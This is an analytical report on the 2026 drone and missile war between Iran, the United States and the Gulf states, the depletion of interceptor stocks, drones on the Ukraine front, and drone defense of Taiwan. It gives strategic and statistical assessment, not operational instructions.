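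Drones strained the defense differently, forcing it to watch a long coastline at low altitude, keeping pilots in the air and exposing radars that had little protection against them. Guns and interceptor drones could relieve much of that strain. The United States sent 10,000 Merops interceptor drones to the region, and Ukraine sent 228 specialists to five countries there. Ukrainian officials say that their interceptor drones succeed more than 60 percent of the time, which would mean fewer than two launches per kill. No comparable cheap weapon exists for ballistic missiles.

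### Why Iran's launches fell

After a week, Iran was launching 83 percent fewer drones and 90 percent fewer ballistic missiles than at the start. The UAE's running totals, reported by Aletihad, Binnie and Janes, show the decline in one country. The table gives the average number of weapons per day.

| Period in 2026 | Ballistic missiles per day | Drones per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 137 | 209 |
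| March 1–3 | 16 | 201 |
| March 4–10 | 11 | 95 |
| March 11–31 | 8 | 24 |

CSIS offers three explanations. American and Israeli aircraft destroyed launchers, stocks and factories; the killing of senior leaders disrupted command; and Iran may have rationed what it had left. ISW's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026) credits the American and Israeli campaign.

Destroyed launchers can explain only part of the fall in ballistic missile launches. Israeli officials estimated that Iran had about 300 launchers on March 3 and 160 on March 11, a drop of almost half. Launches at the UAE fell by about a third over roughly the same period. But the largest drop in launches came a day after the war began, from 137 missiles to an average of 16 a day. If launches had fallen in proportion to the number of launchers, Iran would have needed about 2,500 launchers at the start to have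 300 left on March 3. Israel's claim to have disabled 70 percent of Iran's launchers by day 16 implies that Iran started with little more than 500. Iran more likely fired a large opening salvo that it had prepared in advance, then slowed down.

The fall in drone launches is even harder to attribute to lost launchers, because crews can fire a Shahed from a rail on a pickup truck and drive away. JINSA thought that Iran still had a large stock of drones in late March. Some drones also went to other countries instead of the UAE. Saudi Arabia faced about six a day in the first ten days and 29 a day between March 10 and 16, which would account for about a third of the UAE's drop from 95 a day to 24.

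Launches also recovered at times. Kuwait reported a resurgence on day 15, and the UAE engaged 20 ballistic missiles on March 28, more than its daily average for March 1 to 3. Binnie had reported in mid-March that missile attacks on the UAE had not declined since the third day. A force that had run out of missiles or launchers could not have done this, so rationing or broken command must explain part of the decline. The three causes overlap, since a commander who expects aircraft to destroy any launcher that fires has reason to fire less often.

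The one-sided salvo equation includes none of these causes because it takes the number of incoming drones as given, so nothing the defender does can make the next raid smaller. Suppose an attacker launches 500 drones a day and the defense stops 90 percent, so 50 get through. If bombing cuts launches by 83 percent, 85 drones come and eight or nine get through. Without bombing, the defense would have to engage all 500 drones every day and stop more than 98 percent of them to achieve the same result. A two-sided version could include the loss of launchers, but it would still leave out rationing and failures of command.

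Few countries could defend themselves this way. The United States and Israel struck more than 15,000 targets in the first two weeks and could fly over much of Iran almost freely. Ukraine has no such control of the air over Russia.

### The war after the April ceasefire

The air campaign lasted 39 days and ended in a ceasefire on April 8. The two sides later signed an agreement and the Strait of Hormuz reopened for a time, but the truce broke down in July. After attacks on tankers, the United States bombed Iran, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had fired missiles and drones at American sites in Bahrain and Kuwait (Reuters' *Iran targets sites in Bahrain, Kuwait after wave of US strikes* (2026)). Iran made fewer launches in this round than before the ceasefire, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. Another truce followed in August.

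*Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) describes the war as a stalemate by mid-November. The United States was blockading Iran by sea, but President Trump had held off from more bombing because he had come to believe it would not change the outcome and could provoke attacks on Gulf energy facilities. If that account is right, interception rates do not capture the full effect of Iran's drones and missiles, because its remaining arsenal deterred a much stronger opponent even though US and partner defenses had stopped about nine in ten of the weapons fired.

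Attacks on shipping continued into December. Vigil Consilium's *Iran–Gulf weekly brief* (2026) lists strikes on a gas tanker in the strait on December 2 and on two tankers off the UAE's east coast on December 4 and 5. An American F-16 came down near the strait on December 4, and the cause is disputed. The Houthis also fired at Saudi Arabia, and debris from one of their missiles wounded four people in Riyadh.

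### Interceptor stocks

The United States had about 2,330 Patriot PAC-3 interceptors before the war and used 1,060 to 1,430 of them by the April ceasefire, according to CSIS estimates listed in Small Wars Journal. At $3.9 million each, the interceptors used cost $4.1 billion to $5.6 billion. The table combines several CSIS estimates for American stocks, with a dash where CSIS's July update gives no figure.

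| Interceptor | Share used by April 8 | Left in late July | Time to return to the prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 | 45–61% | under 1,000 | three years or more |
| THAAD | about half | about 250 | three years or more |
| Standard Missile-3 and -6 | about a third | – | about two years |

ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) gives CSIS's low estimate for Patriots in July as 759. According to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, Navy ships used fewer interceptors because no ship able to fire them operated inside the Persian Gulf before the ceasefire.

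CSIS estimates the stocks by adding up the deliveries in budget documents, subtracting 5 percent for training and testing, and working out wartime use partly from Gulf governments' figures. Its estimate of the war's cost assumes that American forces shot down 40 to 60 percent of the incoming weapons. They would have fired about 50 percent more interceptors at the high end of that range than at the low end.

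A U.S. official told ABC News that the estimates roughly matched actual use. However, Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) cites a CNN report that the war had used nearly 80 percent of the THAAD interceptors and half of the Patriots. Both estimates indicate a serious shortage but differ on which interceptor is closer to running out. The Pentagon's spokesman said the military had everything it needed.

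The Gulf states' stocks are even less certain. In March, JINSA estimated that Bahrain had used 87 percent of its Patriots, the UAE and Kuwait about 75 percent each, and Qatar about 40 percent. Saudi Arabia may have used only about 10 percent of its various interceptors. JINSA based these figures on estimates of prewar stocks and likely use, and warns that American help could have reduced actual use. Because each country owns its own missiles, Bahrain could run out while Saudi Arabia still had plenty. JINSA recommends using the most suitable interceptor in the region against each threat, whichever country owns it.

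Lockheed Martin makes about 650 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year, and about half go to the United States. At 325 a year, replacing the 1,060 to 1,430 used by April would take about 3.3 to 4.4 years. The company plans to raise output to 2,000 a year by 2030, and in July the Army gave it a contract worth up to $58.6 billion, according to Army Times. But the 3,203 interceptors in the Army's fiscal 2027 request would not start to arrive until May 2029.

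Deliveries of THAAD interceptors have resumed sooner than planned, apparently because the United States moved ahead of its allies in the queue. Saudi Arabia is still waiting for some of the 360 interceptors it ordered in 2017.

Ukraine competes for the same Patriot interceptors. It has received a little more than 600 from all its allies since 2022, and American forces fired about twice that many in 39 days. The war with Iran therefore contributed to Ukraine's low interception rate against Russian ballistic missiles in the fall of 2026.

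## Drones used to hold ground: front-line data, exercises and wargames

An army can hold its ground even when it can't keep drones off its cities. In November 2026, 1,137 Russian long-range drones got past Ukraine's air defenses, but Russia's army gained almost no territory that autumn. *Russia Is Losing In Ukraine. Three Numbers Explain Why* (Axe, 2026) cites one mapper who puts Russia's net gain since August at 6 square miles and a group that counts a net loss of 100 square miles in three months. Most of the drones that matter at the front are small first-person-view models that cost a few hundred dollars each.

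Both armies in Ukraine fly drones, but attackers suffer more because they have to leave cover. Troops can easily protect a fixed position from drones, according to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a RUSI paper based on visits to Ukrainian units. Soldiers crossing a field and the trucks that supply them have no such protection.

### The kill zone and the rate of advance

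Drones caused less than 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and up to 80 percent in 2025, according to Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), which cites the French institute Ifri. In mid-2026, drones caused up to 90 percent of Russian casualties, whereas artillery caused about 80 percent when the war began, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits*.

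Drones make any movement dangerous in an area near the front that soldiers call the kill zone. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) puts its depth at 15 to 25 kilometers from the front line, and Watling describes a belt of about 30 kilometers. Neither army has been able to gather large forces within 30 kilometers of the front. Between August 1 and 24, 2025, Ukrainian reconnaissance found 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometers of the line, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Russia now attacks mostly with groups of one to three soldiers on foot.

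Soldiers' losses add up as they advance, as losses do for drones crossing Ukraine's belts of mobile teams. A group that lost 5 percent of its soldiers in every kilometer would have 60 percent left after 10 kilometers and 36 percent after 20. The 5 percent rate is hypothetical, but the resulting 64 percent loss over 20 kilometers roughly fits reports, cited by Euromaidan Press, that 60 to 70 percent of Russian soldiers in assaults on foot or in unarmored vehicles fall before they reach Ukrainian positions. The real danger is concentrated near the front, since Watling found that most kills by first-person-view drones happen within three kilometers of Ukraine's forward positions, on either side.

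Russia's advance slowed sharply in 2026. The table gives the Institute for the Study of War's figures.

| Period | Russian advance per day |
|---|---|
| January–April 2025 | 9.8 km² |
| All of 2025 | 13.2 km² |
| January–April 2026, without areas Russia had only infiltrated | 2.9 km² |
| January 1–May 21, 2026, with those areas | 4.6 km² |

In April 2026 Russia had a net loss of 116 square kilometers. Drones were already causing most casualties in 2025, when Russia was advancing more than twice as fast, so their share of casualties cannot explain the slowdown. The difference was that Ukraine had gained the better drone force. From August 2025, Ukraine hunted the operators of Rubikon, Russia's elite drone unit. Early in 2026 SpaceX cut off Russian users of its Starlink satellite network, and by spring Ukrainian drones were hitting trucks more than 100 kilometers behind the line. Oleksandr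 Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, claimed in June that Ukraine had 1.5 first-person-view drones for every Russian one.

Drones have helped attackers too. Russia took Pokrovsk after 22 months, largely by using drones to cut the defenders' supply roads. In March 2026, Ukrainian armored vehicles got 19 kilometers behind previously observed Russian positions. Ukraine had first struck Russian air defenses and supplies, and its drones controlled the air locally. The Institute for the Study of War judges that such attacks were impossible in 2025. A defender therefore benefits from drones only while they can still fly and its supplies still arrive.

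### How good the casualty figures are

Nearly all the numbers come from Ukraine. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) reports 302,000 Russian casualties from drones by late October. Euromaidan Press had projected 390,000 casualties from all causes for the whole year, or about 320,000 by that date, which would make the drones' share 94 percent. The true share on Ukraine's figures must be lower, because October turned out to be Russia's worst month of the war (Rushton, *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, 2026).

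Claims about equipment are easier to check. Ukraine claimed 12,066 Russian tanks by June 2026, of which Euromaidan Press counts 4,394 as confirmed. For rocket launchers the figures are 1,901 and 598. The gap includes both equipment that was destroyed but never filmed and equipment that survived. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones destroy only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as Ukraine publicly claims, because crews recover and repair many damaged guns. Syrskyi put Russian deaths in 2025 at about 110,000, while Euromaidan Press estimates 182,000 from nearly the same total of killed and wounded.

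Ukraine's method of counting kills probably favors drones over other weapons. RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026) describes how units submit video of their kills and receive points to buy more drones. Drones film their own attacks but mines don't, so if a mine stops a vehicle and a drone then burns it, the video shows a drone kill.

Western officials have also credited drones with making Russian losses much heavier than Ukrainian ones. RBC-Ukraine quotes the British minister John Healey, who put Russian losses at up to 25 for each Ukrainian casualty on some parts of the front, compared with about six earlier. His figure describes the parts of the front where the ratio most favors Ukraine, and Britain is Ukraine's ally.

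Even Ukraine's numbers imply that most drones hit nobody. Axe gives figures of 25,000 drones and 2,000 Russian casualties a day, which is at least 12 drones per casualty. At $500 per drone, that is about $6,250 per casualty.

### Mines, artillery and manpower

Drones are only one of the weapons that stop an assault. Ukrainian troops also lay mines, many of them by drone, on the routes they expect an attack to take, often while the attackers are still gathering. The effects of the two weapons are hard to separate because minefields slow vehicles enough for drones to hit them, and drones overhead stop engineers from clearing the mines.

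Artillery can destroy dug-in positions and keep firing in bad weather and under heavy jamming, which small drones cannot do. The weather makes a measurable difference. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that when Russia attacked in fog toward Kramatorsk and Sloviansk on November 13, 2026, the drone forces' count of Russians hit that day fell 36 percent, from 688 to 437. There were probably more soldiers than usual to hit that day.

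Ukraine relies on drones partly because it is short of infantry, and Watling blames that shortage for the thin lines that Russian soldiers slip through. Officers in Ukrainian drone regiments told him that they use first-person-view drones very inefficiently because they lack other weapons. Russia sends poorly trained infantry forward with little support. Rushton quotes Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps as saying that a Russian commander with a deadline "loses the ability to stop an unsuccessful attack." Some of the losses credited to drones therefore result from how Russia attacks.

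A few Ukrainian units spend days finding and destroying drone crews, guns and supply routes before any infantry moves, then attack with armor, jamming and artillery together. Two of their commanders estimate losses of 5 to 10 percent in successful attacks of this kind, compared with up to 50 percent in failed attacks without these methods. Because the estimate compares successes with failures, it exaggerates the benefit of the method.

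Other armies might also stop more drones. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* raises the possibility that counter-drone systems will reach parity with drones in many future conflicts, and calls for more research by trained analysts. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, told Reuters it was too soon to write off the tank.

### Hedgehog 2025

The most quoted NATO exercise result comes from Hedgehog, held in Estonia in 2025. Ohio State University's *Cheap Weapons, Expensive Consequences* reports that ten Ukrainian drone operators neutralized two NATO battalions in less than a day. A battalion usually has at least several hundred soldiers.

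That account omits the rules for scoring hits, and the result depends heavily on them. Exercises don't fire live warheads at allied troops, so someone has to decide what each simulated hit would have done. Suppose, for illustration, that the operators hit 60 armored vehicles once each. If one hit counts as a kill, a battalion has lost all its vehicles. Watling reports that a suitably modified armored vehicle can take 10 to 15 hits from first-person-view drones with repairable damage. If it takes ten hits to destroy a vehicle, 60 hits would destroy six at most. Trucks and soldiers in the open would fare much worse. The result also depends on whether the battalions could jam the drones, shoot at them or attack their operators.

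The safest inference from Hedgehog is that the operators could find the troops, because searching and hiding are real in an exercise even though the explosions are simulated. This is good evidence that these battalions had not learned to hide from drones. The exercise is a poor guide to how many operators it would take to stop two battalions in a war, particularly since troops who had lost this way once would dig in, spread out and bring nets and jammers the next time.

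In a wargame, players make decisions on a map or a computer, and the designers set the probability that each weapon works. The game can reveal that a plan depends on a port the enemy will obviously destroy, or that players run out of missiles in the first week. It cannot establish how often a drone hits a ship, because the designers supply that number. Repeating the game with different probabilities shows how much they affect the outcome.

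### Drones against an invasion fleet

A Chinese invasion force would have to cross the 170-kilometer-wide Taiwan Strait, where ships cannot dig in as troops on land can. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), an early study of drones in such a war, combined research on the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine with a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based wargame. The exercise was meant to generate ideas for using drones, not to test whether Taiwan would win.

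The 2024 study judged China better placed to use drones than the United States or Taiwan, because China already had a large and varied fleet while American forces would have to fly more expensive long-range drones from far away. It recommended cheap autonomous attack drones that could overwhelm the Chinese navy's defenses, but concluded that drones alone would not win the war.

In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) moved the launch points to Taiwan itself, where shorter-range and therefore cheaper drones could reach the fleet. Their proposed "hellscape" has four layers of attack by drones, missiles, mines and drone boats, starting 80 kilometers from the coast and growing denser toward the beaches. The long-range attack drones need a range of at least 300 kilometers so that they can launch from many places and search for targets. Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that China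 jams satellite navigation and communications, so the weapons strike any ship they meet instead of picking out the valuable ones.

They expect fighters, warships and jammers to protect the fleet, but even destroyers carry a limited number of interceptors. Landing craft have only guns and shoulder-fired missiles. The proposal also requires tens of thousands of drones, plus mobile launchers and air defenses that survive the opening Chinese bombardment.

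By one calculation, a raid of 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles damages about ten ships. The drones alone would probably hit two or three, or one ship for every 33 to 50 drones, and the missiles account for the other seven or so. The drones could add two ships or many more, depending on how many the missiles would have hit without them. China has more than 140 major surface warships, so Taiwan would need repeated raids, but it has a limited stock of antiship missiles.

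Damaging ten ships may also achieve less than it seems. Each drone would carry 50 to 100 kilograms of explosive. Pettyjohn and Campbell think that is unlikely to sink a ship but enough to wreck its electronics. By Cowden's rule of thumb, it would take 6 to 12 such hits to put an 8,000-ton warship out of action. If a quarter of the fleet carried troops and every ship were equally likely to be hit, only two or three of the ten would be troop ships.

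Those few could still matter a great deal. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the Chinese navy can land only 19,000 troops in one trip, so each ship would have to cross several times, and a ship lost on the first crossing would be unavailable for all the later ones.

The strongest objection is that China can use drones too. One argument, published in Small Wars Journal, is that China could send thousands of cheap drones for the price of one Patriot interceptor and overwhelm Taiwan's defenses. That number is exaggerated, since a $3.9 million interceptor costs as much as about 1,000 drones at $4,000 each, and the small quadcopters in that example cannot fly across the strait. Longer-range drones could, but they cost more. CNA, an American research organization, found that Chinese military writers were discussing drones for a blockade as well as a landing. A blockading fleet could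 stay more than 80 kilometers offshore, out of the hellscape's reach.

### Cogan and Panda's conditions

The political scientists Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones would help Taiwan by raising an invader's losses, complicating its supply and making the outcome harder to predict, which could discourage an attack. They apply Glaser and Kaufmann's approach to the offense-defense balance, which considers cost, territorial goals, how well each side chooses its forces and how it uses them. Taiwan would get these benefits only if it buys drones cost-effectively, can keep producing them, changes its doctrine and can overcome Chinese countermeasures.

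According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, Taiwan did not yet meet the first three conditions in early 2026. President Lai's special defense budget set aside NT$900 billion for American weapons and NT$300 billion for Taiwanese ones. Taiwan was making 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year and aimed for 180,000 by 2028. At the rate Axe gives for the front in Ukraine, 10,000 drones would last less than half a day. An invasion fleet has far fewer targets than a 1,200-kilometer front, which would make the drones last longer, but its defenses would also stop more of them. Training still concentrated on basic flying, and Taiwan planned to use drones mainly for reconnaissance.

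The last condition is the hardest to judge before a war. The Institute for the Study of War's *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics* notes that Ukraine had not found a way to counter the helicopters Russia used against Ukrainian drone boats, and that jamming regularly disrupted drones on both sides. Cogan and Panda accept that countermeasures can change the result, and describe the balance in the Taiwan Strait as dynamic. On the Ukrainian front, the advantage in drones passed from Russia to Ukraine in about a year.
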